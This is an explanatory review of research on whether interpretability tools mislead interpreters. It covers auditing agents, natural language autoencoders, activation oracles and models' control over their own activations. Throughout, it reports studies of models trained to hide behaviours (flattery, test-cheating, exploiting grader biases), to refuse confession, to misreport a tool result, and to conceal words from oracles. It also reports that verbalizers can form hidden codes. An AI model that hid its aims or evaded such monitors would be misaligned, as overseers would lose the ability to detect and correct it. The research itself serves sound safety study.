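Researchers often judge an explanation by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same prediction as the model. All three explanations of the bail model scored above 97%. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even 100% fidelity would not be enough. Their example has one feature that people find acceptable, x₁, and one that they do not, x₂.

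Model: predict 1 if x₂ ≥ 0

Explanation: predict 1 if x₁ ≥ 0

If x₁ and x₂ are equal for everyone in the data, the two rules always give the same output. The explanation then has perfect fidelity, even though it includes a feature the model doesn't use and omits the only one it does.

Features in real data are rarely identical, but a postcode can partly reveal someone's race, and several such features together can reveal more. Lakkaraju and Bastani show that a misleading explanation exists whenever the acceptable features can reconstruct the forbidden ones closely enough and a simple set of rules can express the result.

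An experiment can expose the substitution by changing x₂ for one defendant, leaving x₁ alone and running the model again. If the prediction changes, the explanation was wrong about the cause. Checking more defendants from the same population will not expose the substitution. In a small follow-up, six students could explore the bail model through an interactive tool that could show, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one student trusted the model.

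The labels on a sparse autoencoder's features could mislead in the same way, although this is an inference. If two concepts always occur together in the passages an interpreter reads, a label can fit every passage and still name the wrong concept. Interventions such as replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model are a better test because they change only one concept.

### Why did saliency maps make no difference?

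A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs. Some guessed alone, and others also saw the guess of a fairly accurate model, with or without a map. The accurate maps came from that model and mostly highlighted the eyes, mouth and lines on the face. The faulty maps came from another model, which the researchers had trained to rely partly on the background. The random maps highlighted patches near the edge of the picture.

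Seeing the model's guess cut the average error from 10.0 years to 8.4. The error was 8.0 years when an accurate map was added, 8.5 with a faulty map and 8.7 with a random one, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The maps also didn't significantly change how closely people followed the model, which was the trial's measure of trust. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the accurate ones. The trial was large enough to detect big effects but not to rule out modest ones, such as accurate maps moving guesses about a year closer to the model's, or random maps moving them about a year and a half further away.

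The bail study differs in how it measured trust, since deciding whether to deploy a model is not the same as following its guess about one photograph. But a more recent experiment suggests that this difference can't fully explain the results. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted who would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would have reached by predicting that every candidate would pass.

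Some participants saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a line about who had built the model. A second group also saw the model's accuracy figures, and a third saw all of that plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The added information was true, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the rule. The extra detail did not significantly change some ratings, including those for gender bias and overall ethics, but it did raise agreement, the kind of measure that the saliency maps had left unchanged.

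The difference is more likely due to how much people could judge for themselves. Anyone can look at a face and see whether a guess of 40 is plausible. The law students saw no defendants, and few people can tell from a profile who will pass the bar exam. The explanations also differed in content. People already object to the use of race in bail decisions, while a highlighted patch of wall has no such meaning. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so this remains conjecture.

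If this is right, an interpreter is in a position closer to that of the law students, because someone who has to decide whether a model intends to deceive usually has no independent view of the answer. The saliency result is not very reassuring either, because people who saw a map that highlighted the background should have become more suspicious, and on average they did not.

### Explanations in words

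Fluent explanations from language models seem to make people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave school leavers exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were mostly too hard for them. Each person saw eight answers from an AI, four of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Each of the five groups of 25 saw a different kind of explanation, one of which was the reasoning trace, the text that some models write before they answer.

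The table gives the share of right and wrong answers that each group accepted. The figures for wrong answers and for sensitivity (d′) are calculated from the paper's published results.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.2 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% | 0.3 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |
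| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not quite support this, since the full reasoning trace did at least as well on d′, which measures that ability. The groups differ more clearly in their decision thresholds. The trace and the one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer, while the two-sided explanation did not. People given no explanation did worst on the paper's measure of false trust, because 47% of the answers they accepted were wrong. With only about 200 judgements per group, many of these differences could be due to chance.

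Larger studies confirm that persuasive explanations can lead people to trust wrong answers. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), more than 200 participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as correct ones, especially on hard tasks. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier preregistered experiment with 1,192 participants, found a similar result for news headlines.

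Knowing the subject does not seem to be enough to protect people from being swayed by a model's explanations. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes a test in which experts worked with models that first identify concepts people can name and then base a prediction on them. Experts who could only read the concepts agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. Those who could correct the concepts agreed with its initial predictions 66% of the time and were more accurate overall. This fits the follow-up to the bail study, in which people were more sceptical when they could question the model.

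Explanations can also improve decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), explanations designed to reveal racial bias in a model's parole recommendations made people's decisions somewhat fairer, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. The researchers could not explain the gain in fairness, since they had balanced the explanations so that following them would bring no advantage.

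### What about interpretability researchers?

No published study appears to have tested whether misleading readouts sway interpretability researchers. The closest studies tested other things. In *From Input to Output* (2026), for example, two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders rated how plausible an AI agent's explanations of 40 features were. Neither saw the other's ratings or the automatic scores. One researcher's judgments matched those scores for 38 of the features, and the other's for 37. But the most misleading explanation of the bail model was also highly plausible, so agreement about plausibility is weak evidence that an explanation is true.

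Other studies have tested whether people can use the tools. The user study of *ConceptViz* (2025), a program for exploring features, had 12 participants, all computer science students, three of whom had worked on explaining AI. *PatchLens* (2026) reports on 13 newcomers who tried the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens. They could write prompts and find interesting patterns but had trouble judging what the results meant. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) simulated an audit with a language model in place of the human decision-maker.

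*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) concerns language models that explain the behaviour of other AI systems. Its central assumption is that a well-written but wrong explanation misleads the person reading it. The paper calls this plausible but unproven in its setting, and suggests that a test with even ten participants would be useful. Barez and colleagues propose asking people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without an explanation. They warn that such studies are expensive and that the results may depend on who takes part.

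Nobody knows how often a misleading readout would change an interpreter's conclusion. Interpretability researchers know that explanations can be wrong, and they can run experiments that the law students could not. These advantages may protect them better than knowledge of bail law protected the students. But Correll and colleagues cite research in which people who described themselves as AI experts often misread explanations, and experience has given forensic examiners little clear protection from contextual bias.

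### When an AI agent does the investigating

AI agents now carry out some investigations of models. These agents are language models that choose tools, run tests and report what they find. They are easier to experiment on than people, because researchers can run the same agent repeatedly from a fresh start, whereas a person can't forget an answer once they know it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours for such agents to find. The 14 behaviours include flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

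The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could always chat with the target model. The researchers compared 13 tool configurations, running each 16 times on every target model. At the end of each run, the agent listed ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any was right. Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, but the agent succeeded in only 35.5% of runs when it could only chat.

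The most useful tools had a helper model write many varied prompts, ran them on the target and gave the agent all the results, without looking inside the target. They raised success to as much as 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations had mixed effects. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with the stronger training. One tool, which altered activations to make the target more honest, lowered success across all models to 22.3%.

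Sheshadri and colleagues also had a language model check whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it:

- **The agent underuses good tools.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered a tool for continuing raw text, the agent never called it.
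- **Noise distracts it.** Models that the honesty tool had altered often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Transcripts from an automated auditing program also drew it away from its own tests and towards the program's early suspicions.
- **It fails to turn evidence into the right idea.** One target cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

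A human interpreter could also fail in each of these ways, although the benchmark does not test people. In an earlier auditing game, three of four human teams found the hidden objective, so skilled people can succeed at such tasks. That result does not show how many false leads the teams followed.

### Readouts can shift an agent's threshold

Researchers had trained the target models in AuditBench to behave unusually. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that arose without such training. For example, one model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They ran such edits to find out which ones changed the target's behaviour, then asked AI agents to predict which edits would do so from a transcript, with or without tools that read the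 target's activations.

None of the tools improved the predictions. On its own, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified 73% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 74% of those that did not. With descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the figures became 63% and 81%. d′ barely moved, from about 1.26 to 1.21, but the agent required more evidence before predicting a change. A confession might similarly shift an examiner's threshold, but it would make the examiner less cautious.

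Gemini-3.1-Pro did worse. Without tools, it gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one 79.3% of the time. With NLA descriptions, this fell to 65.4%. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.6.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which a readout misled the agent. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and the target looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xQc is one. The agent concluded that the target had come up with a celebrity's name on its own and that changing the default setting would make no difference. Without the descriptions, the agent had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting and had leaned towards the right answer.

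The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the claims in which a causal link existed. The agent had to infer the cause from concepts that appeared near each other, and a reader of feature labels has to do much the same.

### When is an agent's success real?

Researchers often test such agents by checking whether they reproduce published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent had to explain what individual parts of a model do in six tasks that human researchers had already analysed. Its answers often matched theirs, but the study found that a match was weak evidence of good research.

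The published answers could be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 new texts, it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of them. A grader using the published label would mark an agent wrong for noticing this. AuditBench avoids this problem by planting the behaviours itself. But planted behaviours can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, so tools may look more useful on them than on behaviours that arise naturally.

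Scoring only the final answer also hides how the agent reached it. The agent, which designed its own experiments and revised its hypotheses, scored about the same as a simpler system that interpreted one fixed set of results in a single pass.

The agent may have recalled some of its answers from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one of the tasks without giving it any experimental results, it listed the components involved and what each did, as the original paper had described them. Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during the investigation. GPT-5, which graded the answers, also showed signs of remembering the paper. To test whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed increasing noise into the experimental results. Performance stayed roughly level until noise made up about 70% of the mixture and then fell sharply, so memory alone cannot explain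 the agent's success. Before that drop, the agent may have been remembering the answer, or it may have been able to see the pattern through the noise.

An agent can also guess the right explanation without any information from inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models a short description of the 491 case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. The description didn't include the cause. They asked each model ten times for five possible explanations, and all 20 lists began with the one that Anthropic's researchers had reached by looking inside Opus 4.6. If an agent gave this explanation after reading a verbalizer's output, the verbalizer would seem to have helped. Only a comparison with the same agent working without the verbalizer could show whether it did.

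## Can tools that put activations into words be trusted?

Prose is the easiest kind of readout to understand, but it is one of the hardest to check. Researchers can test a probe on examples whose answers they know, whereas nobody knows everything an activation encodes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, gives this as the reason for the second half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which rebuilds the activation from the description. If the rebuilding succeeds, the description must contain a good deal of information about the activation, but this doesn't show that the description is true.

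### How does a natural language autoencoder work?

An NLA has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbalizer a fixed prompt to describe a vector, and they insert the activation in place of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs without access to the text that the target model was processing. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs. It is cut off at the layer the activation came from, and an extra step turns its own last activation into an estimate of the original.

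Training brings the guess closer to the original. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstructor's guess, the loss is the average squared distance between the activation and the guess:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns to reduce this error directly. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer by giving higher rewards to descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

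Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares the loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. In the first stage, the warm start, both parts learn from summaries that another Claude model wrote. This brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. Joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so even a finished NLA leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained.

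This loss doesn't require the description to be true. The description affects the loss only through AR(z), so two descriptions that lead the reconstructor to the same guess earn the same reward, even if one is true and the other false. The description doesn't have to be readable either. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. A passport number similarly identifies a traveller without describing them.

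### How often are the descriptions wrong?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input text from NLA descriptions and check them against that text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly constant through training even as reconstruction improved.

The verbalizer's claims about the theme of a text were more reliable than its claims about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report a similar case in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. The text announced a university event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The verbalizer correctly described a Korean language event at a university, but placed it at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

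The warm start may partly explain the false claims. The model that wrote the summaries had access to the text and was invited to include specific examples. The verbalizer learned to write in the same style, but it receives only one activation, which may not contain those details. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the finding that false claims tend to be close to the truth.

Claims that recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give them more weight in practice. This is sensible, but the descriptions come from the same verbalizer, so they don't independently confirm each other.

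A false claim should not help the reconstructor, so deleting one should hurt reconstruction less than deleting a true one. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, this held on average, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to settle whether any particular claim was true.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) applied a stricter test to a publicly released NLA for a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The test changed each claim to a false alternative, rather than deleting it, and measured whether reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound, because the test is insensitive. In one control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But even if it caught just 28% of the claims that mattered, the true share would be under 8%. A high reconstruction score is therefore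 weak evidence that any given detail is right.

Training can reduce the false claims, but it can also make the descriptions vaguer. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that another model judged accurate. When they applied it throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, the Korean event became an academic event in a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only for a short final phase improved accuracy with little extra vagueness.

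However, the judge in that experiment could check only claims about the text and what was likely to come next. It ignored claims about the target model's inner state, which an auditor most wants to rely on. The error rates that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured have the same limit. A verbalizer that stops misquoting the text might still be wrong about the model's motives, and its more accurate quotations could lead an interpreter to trust it too much.

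More training does not reliably fix the problem either. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several tests over 500 rounds of training, and scores on all of them improved during the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the target had solved mathematics problems and when a book had been written. One possible reason is that the verbalizer replaces information that would help an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor.

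These errors are accidents. They occur on ordinary web text, and nothing suggests that the target model does anything to bring them about.

### Could the words carry a hidden code?

Because the two parts train together, they could develop a code in which descriptions carry information that the reconstructor uses but no human would see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, all of which preserve the meaning. If the reconstructor depended on particular phrases or their order, the FVE should have fallen sharply. It fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising the descriptions in two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but a summary also removes information, so this is not clear evidence of a code.

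Dingeto found the same thing in the Qwen NLA. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but got much worse when the content words were masked, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the general topic.

A code could still pass these tests if it used ordinary words with the wrong meanings. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "mirror" whenever the activation encoded a lamp. The reconstructor would learn the substitution, and a French translation with "miroir" might work just as well. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace listings in which the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed similar codes, in which reconstruction depended on words that were false.

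Replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output revealed the coding. Reconstruction depended on 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded positions with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% with the new one. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, true claims should have lost influence too, but they didn't.

No one has shown such codes in an NLA for a large model, and the paraphrase results are mildly reassuring. But those results are better at ruling out codes that depend on phrasing than codes that depend on false content. The codes arise from the tool's training rather than the target's, and they require no intent. Dingeto also found that an adversary could make false explanations score well on reconstruction, so the score is an even less reliable guide to truth when someone is trying to exploit it.

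### Whose knowledge does a verbalizer report?

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can add facts from its own training. If an activation indicates that the text was about the United States, the verbalizer can add that the currency is the dollar, whether or not the target model encodes that fact. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether verbalizers also convey privileged information, meaning facts about a model that can be learned from its internals but not by questioning it.

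Li and colleagues studied two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an unmodified language model and asks it to continue. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the model to answer questions about activations. They compared both methods with the same language model given only the original text, using six sets of factual questions that earlier researchers had used to show that such methods work. For Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text-only model both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 68%, LIT 61%, and Patchscopes 27%. A verbalizer could therefore pass these benchmarks without any access to the target's internals.

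Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This method matched LIT on most of the tasks. A tool that seems to reveal a model's thoughts may only be recovering its input, a problem researchers call text inversion.

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues trained the target on facts about imaginary people that the verbalizer had not been trained on. In the first of three versions, the facts matched what one might guess from the people's names. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, both the names and the facts were entirely invented. The table shows how often each method gave the right country of origin.

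| Facts taught to the target | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable from the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizers did well only when the correct answers were guessable. When they were given activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones.

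A more charitable explanation for these failures is that the facts may not have been in the activations. In a larger version of the fantasy test, a simple probe trained on the activations got only 18% to 38% right, with at most ten possible answers to each question. No verbalizer can report facts that aren't there, but a trustworthy one would then give no answer. In a further test, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on the fantasy facts. LIT still gave the right answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but any others could only have come from the verbalizer's own training. This error is also accidental, but it is troubling because the answer looks the same whichever model it comes from.

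Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, and their models were small, but their critique still applies in part. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests they use to show that NLA descriptions become more informative. A similar doubt affects their best auditing result. They trained an NLA for the model with an implanted aim of exploiting its grader's biases, and the NLA's descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about those biases. The NLA's training text did not include the study, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the model, so it had the study in its weights and may have supplied the name itself.

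The activation must have mattered somewhat, because the NLA for a later layer did not reveal the implanted aim. An auditor trying to find out what a model has learned may not need to know which copy reveals the secret, but the distinction matters a great deal for claiming that the model was thinking about the study at that moment.

Bazzani and Mossing provide the best answer to the critique so far. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. They gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations from reading that text. Across 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen was nearly always more accurate with the descriptions. Recovering the text cannot explain this advantage, because the comparison was with Qwen reading the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen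 from the text alone, so the descriptions did not reveal anything a good reader could not have found there. They revealed something that Qwen had picked up but could not or would not report when asked.

### Do activation oracles do better?

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. An auditor can ask whether the target represents the user as a child instead of hoping that a description mentions it. But the question suggests a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by ten percentage points. When asked about a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

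Other tests found similar problems. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles that answered in their own words were right 22% of the time for Gemma-2-9B and 43% for the larger Gemma-3-27B. Choosing from fixed options raised these figures to 59% and 55%. Some wrong answers repeated a word from the question, such as "secret", and others repeated a word from the target's prompt, such as "password". The oracle's confidence was useful for spotting wrong answers with the larger model, where a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one about 91% of the time. It was less useful with the smaller model, where the figure was 67%.

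Text inversion makes it hard to tell how good any oracle is. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) introduces tests designed to resist it, including one that checks whether the oracle relies on the activation rather than on surface patterns in the text, but still describes evaluation as hard, mainly because of text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues found that neither NLA descriptions nor oracles helped their agents predict a model's behaviour.

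### What supports the descriptions?

If a description captures something the target model uses, changing the description should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the edit made the model end its line with "mouse" or "house".

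In a second experiment, a system prompt promised the model a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at one token of the prompt. With this edit, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit did not specify which numbers to choose, so it seems to have changed how the model represented its situation. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not reappear when the researchers tried it through Anthropic's public service.

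These results show that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that the target responds to. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer's description was true. Adding a vector that means "mouse, not rabbit" might change the rhyme even if the original activation contained no plan to write "rabbit". A useful control would be to make the same edit to an invented description. If that worked equally well, the success would not depend on the verbalizer's description.

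Evidence from outside the NLA is more convincing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case where it answered in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Attribution graphs also supported the NLA's account of the 491 case. When researchers changed how realistic a test was, signs in the NLA's descriptions that the model suspected a test rose and fell as expected.

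The training data confirm the hypothesis but don't show that the NLA was needed to reach it. In the guessing test that Karvonen and colleagues also used for the 491 case, Claude Opus 4.1 put faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 in three of ten, with no information from inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them, and the present evidence justifies only about that much trust in the descriptions.

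### Can a verbalizer learn to miss what a model hides?

An auditor who suspects a model of hiding something might train an oracle on that model's activations, expecting it to specialize in reading them. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can backfire. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game, each giving clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. Then they trained oracles on activations from different copies and asked each oracle for the secret word.

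| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models trained only on the game, which gave helpful clues. All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about the word, and the differences were smaller.

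The blind spot was specific to the word hidden by the model the oracle was trained on. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a leaf-hiding model tended to miss "leaf" but not "moon", and the oracle trained on a moon-hiding model did the reverse. A probe could still detect the missed word inside the failing oracle, and removing the effects of training from some of the oracle's middle layers made the word much more likely to appear in its answer. The failing oracles were often confident in another word, so an auditor could not rely on low confidence as a warning.

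An oracle can acquire a blind spot from the activations it is trained on, even if it isn't a copy of the model that hides the word. All the oracles in the experiment started from the same original Qwen3-8B and had the same training questions, differing only in which model supplied the activations. The blind spot may have formed because the word left a trace in nearly every activation the oracle saw, so the trace never helped it tell one answer from another and it learned to ignore it.

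The same could happen to an NLA. If a hidden concept adds the same amount to every activation, the reconstructor can learn to add that amount automatically. The verbalizer then gets no reward for mentioning the concept. This follows from the loss, but nobody appears to have tested it.

A verbalizer copied from the target may also inherit any reluctance the target has learned. The evidence is mixed. The NLA that named the Oxford study began as a copy of a model trained to conceal its motive, yet mentioned that motive more often as training of the NLA progressed. Copying therefore does not always pass on concealment. But this evidence comes from a single model, and its NLA was trained on general text, which may seldom have activated the hidden motive.

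The blind spot is an effect of training. The target models had learned to keep a word secret from the other player in a game, and nothing suggests that they represented an oracle or tried to mislead one. None of the other failures described here shows intent either.

The results also suggest a partial remedy, using a verbalizer trained before the concealment began. Bersia and Gaintseva's most successful oracle was trained on the original model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers trained on four original models were applied unchanged to twelve versions that hid a secret word, and they stated the word at 14% to 27% of the positions tested. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a word-hiding model's activations and those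 of its original, and recovered the word for most of the models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already do something similar. They usually start their NLAs for Claude from early snapshots of a model, and they find that these NLAs seem to work on later versions. This protects an auditor only against concealment that arises after the snapshot. If a model learned to hide something before then, every available copy may hide it too.

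## Can a model control its own activations?

Verbalizers can mislead an interpreter without the target model doing anything. A model would need activation control to mislead an interpreter through its own internals. Activation control is the ability to change one's activations when asked or rewarded for doing so. Language models have some of this ability. They are good at adding a named concept to their activations, but much worse at removing one or at changing a score that nobody has explained to them.

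### The copying test

The basic test of whether a model can control its activations comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which mainly studied whether Claude models can report on their internal states. In one experiment, Lindsey added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Another experiment tested whether models can also change their internal states.

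Lindsey told a model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version, Lindsey told the model not to think about aquariums. The model wrote the same sentence both times, so any difference in its activations on that sentence must have come from the instruction.

To measure how strongly the model represents aquariums, Lindsey first gave it the prompt "Tell me about aquariums" and recorded the activation just before the reply. Subtracting the average activation for a list of other words left a concept vector, c, which captures what is distinctive about aquariums. For each token of the copied sentence, with activation h, the strength of the concept is the cosine of the angle between the two:

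cos(h, c) = (h · c) / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

A value near 0 means the activation is unrelated to the concept, and 1 means it points in the same direction. All the Claude models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, though most still represented it slightly in the second case. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Sentences that merely mentioned it, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference or none.

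In older models the concept was still present at the final layer, where the next word is determined, but in Opus 4.1 it had faded by then. An interpreter looking at the middle of the network would have found the concept of aquariums even though the output was an ordinary sentence.

This may not involve introspection, as Lindsey acknowledges. A replication, *internal state control is a general property of llms*, found the same effect in 14 models with publicly available weights, the smallest with about 0.3 billion parameters. It suggests a simple mechanism, in which the instruction marks the coming sentence as important and the model's attention carries the concept along. Such a mechanism would change the interpreter's readout without requiring the model to represent its own activations, let alone represent someone reading them.

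*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* extended the test from holding a word in mind to doing a calculation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", the Jacobian lens showed "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The lens also showed words about the exercise itself, including "thinking", "focused" and "imagery".

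Across many such trials, the target concept almost never appeared when the researchers had not mentioned it. It appeared often when they told the model to focus on it, and at a rate in between when they told the model to ignore it. People similarly have trouble not thinking of a white bear when told not to. However, just mentioning a concept sometimes made it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it, so some of the apparent control may just be an effect of reading the word.

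Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the plain-language summary of this work, reports that when a model fails to keep out a forbidden concept, "damn" and "failure" often appear beside it in the lens. It also reports that the word-like activation patterns the lens reads make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and that Claude has trouble changing the other patterns. The part of a model that people can read most easily may therefore be the part it can control best.

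The lens output can also change when nobody has told the model what to hold in mind. In one trial, researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage about past events. When they asked for the next word, the model continued in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens output. The word did appear when they asked what time the events took place. An interpreter who took its absence to mean that the model was ignoring tense would have been wrong, even though nobody had asked the model to hide anything.

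### How much control do models have?

The most thorough measurements come from *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026), which tested 25 open-weight models from seven families, with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences while following instructions about ten concepts, such as bread, milk and lightning. The researchers measured each concept by projecting the activation h onto the concept's vector c. This projection, (h · c) / ‖c‖, depends on the size of the activation as well as its direction.

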